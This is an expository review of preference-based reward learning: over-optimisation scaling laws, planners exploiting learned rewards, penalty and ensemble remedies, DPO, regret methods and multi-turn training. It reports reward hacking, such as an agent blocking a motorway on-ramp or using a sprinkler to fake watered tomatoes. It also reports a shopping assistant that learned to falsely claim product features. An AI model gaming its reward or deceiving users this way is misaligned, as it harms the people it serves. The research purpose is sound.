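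Zhu and colleagues recover a guarantee by being pessimistic. They consider all the reward functions that remain plausible given the answers, and judge each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. With high probability, the regret is then at most

constant × coverage term × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and δ is the small chance that the bound fails. The coverage term stays small if the comparisons are informative about what an optimal policy does, even if they don't cover every bad action. The result extends to tasks with many steps when annotators compare whole runs by total reward. For neural networks, however, nobody can search through all the plausible reward functions, so practical methods have to approximate this caution.

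Optimising a policy against a more accurate reward model can also improve the true reward much more slowly than using a less accurate one, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves. This happens when the model gives nearly equal rewards to everything the initial policy does, so the agent has little to learn from. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in two tasks with a walking robot, where their fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range and the resulting policy earned much less than one trained on the true rewards. They call this over-optimisation, but a reward that barely separates good steps from mediocre ones could produce the same result without the policy exploiting it.

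### The frozen reward and the curves that followed

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of stopping the comparisons early. They fitted the reward only to clips from the beginning of training and trained the agent on it. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The researchers attribute this to the agent's behaviour moving away from the early clips, which reveal only part of the true reward. Label noise can't be the cause, because the answers came from an error-free simulated annotator.

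Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later measured how the true score rises and falls. They worked with language models and used a large reward model in place of people, so that its score could count as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and grows as their choices differ. With d as its square root, the change in true score was

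- d(α − βd) when the program picked the best of n replies
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the first formula peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

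Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving the policy further than about log M therefore brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with language models very well, but its derivation assumes that the rewards of different replies are unrelated, whereas neighbouring states in a robot task usually have similar rewards. Both studies also treat a whole reply as a single action, so they leave out how errors spread through a sequence of steps.

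### Robots that search harder and do worse

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran the experiment on simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy copied from recordings. At every step it simulates 256 random variations on that policy's next 20 actions, adds up the learned reward for each, and averages the plans with more weight on those that score well. It then carries out the first action of the averaged plan. "Hard search" puts nearly all the weight on the top plan. The table shows true returns:

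| Task and labels | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

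The last column is a control that uses the correct reward. Hard search works well with this reward except on Hopper, so the learned reward must be causing the losses elsewhere. Hopper tends to fall over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon, whichever reward the planner uses. Searching against the learned reward helped in a fifth task, opening a window.

When the annotator made a choice in the drawer task, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, yet under hard search the robot never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. It pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs that the annotator, one of the two researchers, could not tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the robot opened the drawer in six of 10 runs. Without those 55 pairs, it never did, even with the rest ordered correctly. The planner has to choose between plans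 that are nearly alike, and the annotator found those comparisons hardest.

A reward model can therefore pass the usual test of ordering unseen pairs and still be useless to the planner. The model trained on 500 drawer labels ordered 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 over the planner's candidate plans.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a search can lose. If the planner gives equal weight to the best k of N plans, the true gain differs from the predicted gain by at most

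σ × √(N/k − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's errors across the candidate plans. Suppose the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution, and σ is 0.3. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above average, but the possible error is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, so the true result could be 2 below average. The best 64 plans score only about 1.27 above average, but the possible error is 0.52, so a gain of at least 0.75 is certain. Once σ is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no way of weighting the plans can guarantee a gain.

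The bound covers a single choice of plan, and other losses can build up as the robot replans. The evidence is also limited to simulated tasks, usually with 10 or 20 runs per condition.

### Asking again

The most direct remedy is to get feedback on the agent's current behaviour. Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Fresh labels work because they cover the states that optimisation has led to. PEBBLE's relabelling cannot replace them because it adds no new judgements.

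Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of feedback, reward fitting and policy optimisation four times with a small language model. A larger reward model again supplied the feedback in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most of the benefit came in the first three rounds and some always remained. Fitting the reward to all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest.

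Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest option, though it throws away what the policy has learned. When a round started from an over-optimised policy, the policy did not recover, even with a newer reward model.

Fresh feedback requires annotators to stay available throughout training. The agent also has to make a mistake before annotators can penalise it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real car.

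### Staying near familiar behaviour

A designer can instead subtract from the learned reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a trusted reference policy. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty of this kind acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the reference but did not improve the true score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

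In a task with many steps, small changes in action can add up. A driver who steers slightly further left than usual at every moment will soon be off the road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalises changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. It uses the chi-squared divergence, the average of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour, which heavily penalises moving into rarely visited states. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in the cupboard and the new one spends 50%, the chi-squared divergence between their locations is about 24, compared with 1.6 for KL.

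The paper proves that this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, provided that the reward being maximised correlates with the true one under the reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the result, the penalty's strength should be

(standard deviation of the reward being maximised) × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. With r at 1 there is no need for a penalty, and the weaker the correlation, the closer the agent should stay to the reference policy. In experiments, penalising visits beat penalising actions in every environment. But a designer who cannot measure the true reward also doesn't know r.

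The penalty for departing from the reference policy also prevents the agent from improving much on that policy when it is poor. If the designer weakens the penalty to allow more improvement, the agent can exploit the learned reward again.

### Distrusting what the models disagree about

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same labels and lower the reward wherever they disagree. Suppose five models give −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5 for resting in the cupboard, and all give 1 for the dock. The cupboard's mean is 2, but subtracting one standard deviation gives about −0.3, so the robot stays at the dock, as it should. The penalty would also keep the robot at the dock if the cupboard were a better place to wait, so the robot would gather no evidence that it was better.

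The method fails when all the models make the same mistake. In Bakshi and Bose's tests with simulated labels, it raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801, and the robot opened the drawer every time. With human labels it succeeded once in 10 runs, and on the plate task it didn't help. The models' disagreement understated their true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because they had all learned from the same labels.

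Bakshi and Bose's safest method checked the reward model on 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and limited the search accordingly. The robot then completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run, but its return was 6% to 14% lower than that of the copied policy without search. A program had ranked the 100 pairs by true return. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the robot opened the drawer in only five of 10 runs, because that person could not expose errors they shared with the model.

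### Repairing a coded reward

Coded rewards give agents plenty to exploit too. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used four simulated tasks in which maximising a plausible coded reward leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | Flaw in the coded reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
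| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Steering self-driving cars in traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can slow the motorway |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

Most of each reward function is sensible, so their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps it and learns a correction to add to it. PBRR repeats these steps:

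1. It trains a policy on the coded reward plus the current correction.
2. It asks for comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy.
3. It refits the correction to all the answers so far.

Suppose the hallway robot's coded reward gave 2 for the cupboard, but an annotator preferred a run spent at the dock. The correction could fit that preference by raising the dock's reward or lowering the cupboard's. PBRR favours lowering, on the assumption that most harmful errors in coded rewards are overestimates. It does this by adding two terms to the usual preference loss. One penalises corrections to runs that the coded reward already ranked properly, and the other penalises corrections to the preferred run when the coded reward ranked the pair wrongly. Both terms fade over time, so the method can still fix underestimates.

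The alternatives to PBRR included learning a reward from scratch, penalising distance from the reference policy, and learning a correction without PBRR's loss or its choice of runs. After two updates, PBRR was clearly ahead in three tasks and level with learning from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. Several alternatives became unstable, and their policies sometimes got worse as comparisons accumulated. PBRR's policies also outperformed the reference policies, which would not have been possible under a strong penalty for distance from them.

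Each result averages only three training runs, and a simulated annotator with access to the true reward supplied the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once PBRR's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof requires error-free answers, based on regret, about every pair of trajectories, and the simulated annotator sometimes made mistakes. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed everything an agent could exploit.

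### What coded and learned rewards have in common

The hallway robot would also leave its dock if a programmer had set the reward of 2 by hand. The Bellman equation spreads an overestimate regardless of its source, and an agent that optimises more thoroughly is more likely to find it. The penalties also work for both learned and hand-written rewards.

When a coded reward is wrong, it is usually because its designer forgot something or misjudged a trade-off. Its formula still applies in states nobody has visited, so a reward of −1 per step is −1 there too. A learned reward can be right for all the behaviour annotators saw and arbitrary elsewhere. It can also change each time it is refitted, and if refitting adds a constant to every step's reward, the agent may start to seek or avoid the end of a task. However, annotators can correct a learned reward by answering more questions, whereas somebody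 has to notice a flaw in a coded reward and work out how to rewrite it.

Most experiments give coded rewards an unfair advantage, because the reward that trains the control agent also defines success. The results in Bakshi and Bose's "true reward" column can reflect planning failures but not misspecified goals. The four repair tasks are fairer in this respect because each has a separate true reward, and the uncorrected coded rewards also failed on those tasks.

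## Language models: one reply or a whole conversation

Most people who encounter a learned reward do so through a chat model such as ChatGPT. A chat model writes its replies one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the replies alternate with a user's messages. Researchers treat this as a sequential decision process in three ways:

| Framing | State | Action | When reward arrives | What γ weighs |
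|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token is an action | The prompt and all the text so far | The next token | After the last token of the reply | Later tokens in the same reply |
| Each reply is an action | The conversation so far | A whole reply | After every reply | Later replies |
| The conversation is the episode | The conversation so far | A whole reply | Once, at the end of the conversation | The final result, as seen from an earlier reply |

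When a language model produces a token, the next state is certain because it is the existing text plus that token. In a conversation, the state that follows a full reply also includes the user's answer, which the model can influence but not determine.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers rarely discount within a reply. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a score of 1 at the end of a 500-token reply would be worth less than 0.01 at the first token.

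### The standard scheme

In the usual form of training, annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. A reward model learns to give each whole reply a single score that predicts these rankings. A policy gradient algorithm then trains the chat model, token by token, on

reward for a token = −β log[π(token) / π_ref(token)] + the reply's score, if this is the last token

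The first term is the usual penalty, with strength β, for diverging from a reference model, π_ref. The sum includes nothing that happens after the reply, so training uses γ = 1 within a reply and γ = 0 between replies.

Knox and colleagues object that the work behind ChatGPT and Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, does not explain the second choice. If the score is a reward, a model that talks to someone over many turns should add up its scores, as an agent adds up rewards in any other sequential task.

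Suppose a user in a town with two libraries asks when "the library" opens. The conversation ends when the model answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can guess which library the user means, and is right half the time. It can also ask first, which has a reward of −0.1 because it takes up the user's time, and then answer correctly 90% of the time.

| Reply | Expected immediate reward | Action value with γ = 1 | Optimal advantage |
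|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Ask which library | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

If annotators compare immediate rewards, a language model trained with γ = 0 learns to guess, and it would learn to ask only if γ were above two thirds. If annotators compare optimal advantages, the model learns to ask even with γ = 0. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that the reward model has been learning an advantage. This interpretation doesn't change the code, but setting γ to 0 no longer needs a separate justification.

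Raising γ instead would be unsafe with the usual data. Annotators compare only replies to the same conversation, so the predicted preferences stay the same if every reply's score is shifted by an amount that depends only on the conversation so far. This shift doesn't affect the choice of reply when γ is 0, but with a higher γ the model could get more reward by steering users towards subjects where the fitted scores happen to be high.

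### Can annotators foresee the rest of the conversation?

The two readings predict different answers only when a reply affects what happens later. If annotators compare optimal advantages, they should favour the question about the library before they see the rest of the conversation, and seeing it should rarely change their minds. If they prefer the guess, or often change their minds, that would be evidence against the advantage reading.

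Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that annotators favour guesses. They trained three small language models to ask clarifying questions about search queries, many of them ambiguous. Each model wrote six candidate questions per query, and the researchers compared two ways of ranking them. The first used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. In the second, simulated users answered each question, the model answered the query, and the questions were ranked by how many users got the answer they expected.

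The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which reward a system for finding the expected answers without adding wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus rankings from the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus rankings based on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The later answers evidently contained information that the single-reply scores lacked. But the first ranking came from a reward model, and people might have judged the questions more accurately. The comparison also included only clarifying questions, so it did not test whether annotators prefer a guess to a clarifying question.

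Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested two versions of a shopping assistant with 200 people. They trained both versions on preferences from a language model that played the customer. The simulated customer judged one version straight after the conversation, and the other only after learning whether the purchase met its needs. Each person then used one version to shop for a product with hidden features, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution.

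| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. In simulations, training on immediate judgements had taught an assistant to claim that products had features they lacked. A customer would need a correct estimate of what follows to compare optimal advantages, but the assistant's false claims raised the customer's estimate. Marklund and Van Roy's annotator also misunderstood what would happen next, but here the agent causes the false belief, and training rewards it for doing so.

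The assistant was the customers' only source of information, but an annotator with the product specifications could have spotted its false claims immediately. The advantage reading therefore makes the standard scheme consistent only when annotators know enough to foresee a reply's effects. When they don't, Liang and colleagues propose showing them a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

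### Direct preference optimisation as an action-value method

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats the whole reply as one action, whose value is simply its reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same method follows when each token is an action:

1. Under a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference model, the optimal policy satisfies

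   β log[π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

   The right-hand side is the token's advantage.

2. When we add this up over all the tokens in a reply, the state values cancel except for that of the prompt. The sum is the reply's total reward minus V∗(prompt).

3. Two replies to the same prompt share V∗(prompt), so it cancels when we compare them. The logistic formula becomes

   P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ over A of β log[π / π_ref] − Σ over B of β log[π / π_ref])

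DPO adjusts π until this formula predicts the annotators' choices. The raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities then act as action values.

For example, suppose a model writes two-word replies, and only "good morning" earns a reward, of 1. The reference model starts with "good" or "bad" and continues with "morning" or "grief", each with probability one half. With β at 1, the equation gives these scores:

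| Word | Reward | β log[π∗ / π_ref] |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | +0.26 |
| "morning" after "good" | 1 | +0.38 |
| "grief" after "good" | 0 | −0.62 |
| "bad" | 0 | −0.36 |
| Either word after "bad" | 0 | 0 |

"Good" has no reward of its own, but it gets a positive score because it can lead to the rewarded reply. Ordinary optimal advantages are never above zero, but these scores can be, because V∗ is now a kind of average over the reference model's choices instead of the value of the best one. "Good morning" totals 0.64 and each of the other replies totals −0.36, so the totals differ by 1, just as the rewards do.

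Hejna and colleagues' formula is very similar to Rafailov and colleagues' DPO formula, but it assumes that people's preferences depend on regret rather than summed rewards. The two assumptions coincide when people compare complete replies to the same prompt, so DPO's success does not show which one describes people better.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model assigns credit to individual tokens by altering a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model gave low scores to the wrong details and scored the other words about the same as before. Searching for replies with a high total probability also improved the summaries, though a wider search produced much longer and worse ones, which is consistent with over-optimisation. The test with altered details is encouraging, but it consists of only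 a few examples. Comparisons of whole replies determine the scores of individual tokens only if the data contain enough different replies.

### Regret that includes the writer's later mistakes

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* turns its claim that people judge by regret into a training method called RePO. Its definition differs from the one Knox and colleagues use:

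regret of a step = V∗(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

Here μ is the policy that wrote the recorded text. Suppose the best possible solver would finish a maths problem correctly 90% of the time, both before and after a certain step, but the writer would finish it only 50% of the time. The step itself is not a mistake, so its regret is 0 under Knox and colleagues' definition. RePO's definition gives 0.4, because it also counts the errors that the writer is likely to make later. (This ignores the penalty for leaving the reference model.)

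In the resulting formula, a step's score is DPO's score minus a penalty for how far μ will depart from the optimal policy in the rest of the text. RePO estimates this penalty by comparing the probabilities that μ and the model being trained assign to the remaining tokens. A simpler version works without access to μ.

The paper compares RePO with DPO and several of its variants, and with KTO, a method that learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and weights losses and gains differently. These are some of its results for two sizes of the Qwen3 model:

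| Test | DPO, 1.7B | KTO, 1.7B | RePO, 1.7B | DPO, 4B | KTO, 4B | RePO, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (general chat) | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| Minerva (maths unlike the training data) | 16.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

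RePO usually beats DPO, but KTO, which doesn't assume regret, matches or beats RePO on most of these tests. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, RePO beat KTO with the smaller model.

The researchers also cut the endings off correct solutions and added 30,000 pairs that marked the cut versions as worse. This raised DPO's GSM8K score by about five points on the smaller model and left RePO's almost unchanged. The paper concludes that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse. RePO may therefore learn more efficiently, but none of these experiments tests whether people judge by regret, because language models generated the chat data and the preferences in the maths data depended only on whether the answer was correct.

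### Checked answers and credit for single steps

When a program can check the final answer, the result serves as a coded reward at the end of the reply, and researchers don't have to decide what a person's approval measures. *A Regret Minimization Framework* credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. It adds that reliable checks are hard or impossible to write for customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions, so models for these tasks still have to learn from preferences. Those preferences don't have to come from people. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of training for conversations, describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model guided by written principles replaces human annotators.

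Checking only the final answer does not show which steps of a long solution helped. Some researchers therefore train a process reward model, which scores every step. People can label the steps, but this is expensive, so researchers often have a language model complete the solution many times from each step and count how often it succeeds. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of turning these counts into scores. One uses a step's value, which is the chance of success after it, and the other uses its advantage, which is how much the step changes that chance and which the paper calls progress.

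In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and another, in a different partial solution, raises it by 20. If the first solution started at 60% and the second at 30%, the chances are now 55% and 50%. A search that keeps the step with the highest value keeps the harmful one, because that value also reflects the chance of success before the step.

Adding a model's own advantages to its training has no useful effect, because policy gradient algorithms already weight each step by its advantage. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress by how much each step changes the chance that a second policy, the prover, will succeed. That chance barely changes if the prover is so strong that it succeeds even after a useless step, or so weak that it almost always fails. The best provers fall between these extremes and can even be weaker than the model they help to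 train.

With μ now standing for the prover, the training weight for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

The first term includes everything that follows the step, while the second counts only the step's own progress, as TAMER does with praise. If training also added the progress of later steps, the total would be the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance is the same whichever step the model takes, so the prover would no longer help the model choose between steps.

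In mathematics tests with three sizes of Gemma 2, models trained by reinforcement learning with these scores were over 6% more accurate than models rewarded only for the final answer, and their training needed about a fifth as many samples. Earlier automatic step scores had improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

*ScalePRM* (2025) uses "advantage" differently, to mean how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average of several attempts. One of its four schemes removes the penalty on correct steps in failed solutions and the reward for incorrect steps in successful ones. Another gives each token 80% of the whole solution's advantage plus 20% of the sum of the advantages for its own step and all later steps. Because that scheme adds up step scores as rewards, a model could in principle gain by writing correct but unnecessary steps.

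### Learning from whole conversations

When annotators cannot foresee what a reply will lead to, they can judge the finished conversation instead. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake until it leads to a better deal. They trained a small language model to teach a simulated student and used a larger model to compare the lessons.

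Training on comparisons of whole lessons worked better than training on comparisons of single turns. The judge preferred the resulting lessons 55% of the time with a teacher of 770 million parameters and 82% of the time with one of 3 billion. A new method, MTPO, raised these figures to 72% and 95%. MTPO defines a reply's action value as the probability that the finished lesson will beat another lesson by the current teacher, and uses no reward model.

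One of the single-turn comparisons does not fit well with the idea that labels only need to reflect the future. Lang and colleagues continued the lesson after each of two replies and labelled the replies by which finished lesson was better. Teachers trained with reward models fitted to these labels were no better than those trained on a judge's opinion of the single turn. They suggest that the labels became outdated because they measured action values under a policy that training then changed. Optimal advantages would not have this problem, but letting an imperfect teacher finish the lesson does not reveal them.

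REFUEL, the method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduce, keeps such estimates current. It takes a conversation that the current model has been having, writes two different replies at the same point, and lets the model finish both versions. If a reward model scores the finished conversations at 0.7 and 0.4, the difference of 0.3 is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' action values. Training then fits the policy so that

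(1/η) × (log[π / π_old] for the first reply − log[π / π_old] for the second) ≈ 0.3

where π_old is the model before the update and η sets how far it can move. The left side has the same form as DPO's comparison, but REFUEL fits it to action values and repeats the process with new conversations.

The experiments used one language model as the user and another as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the original. All four versions fit the policy the same way.

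| Conversations come from | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Last only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recordings | Any | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The current model | Last only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The current model (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on the model's own conversations and training on every turn each helped, mainly later in the conversation. With 500 test prompts, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter model on the fourth and fifth turns, but not on average.

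Neither study had people judge conversations. *InterMT* (2025) introduces a dataset of human preferences over conversations with text and images, and describes such data as underexplored. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know of no widespread use of multi-turn preferences in training. Some new systems still optimise one turn at a time. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), for example, a voice assistant generates several candidate replies to each user turn, and DPO trains it on pairs of these replies, using the earlier conversation as context but not the user's next response.
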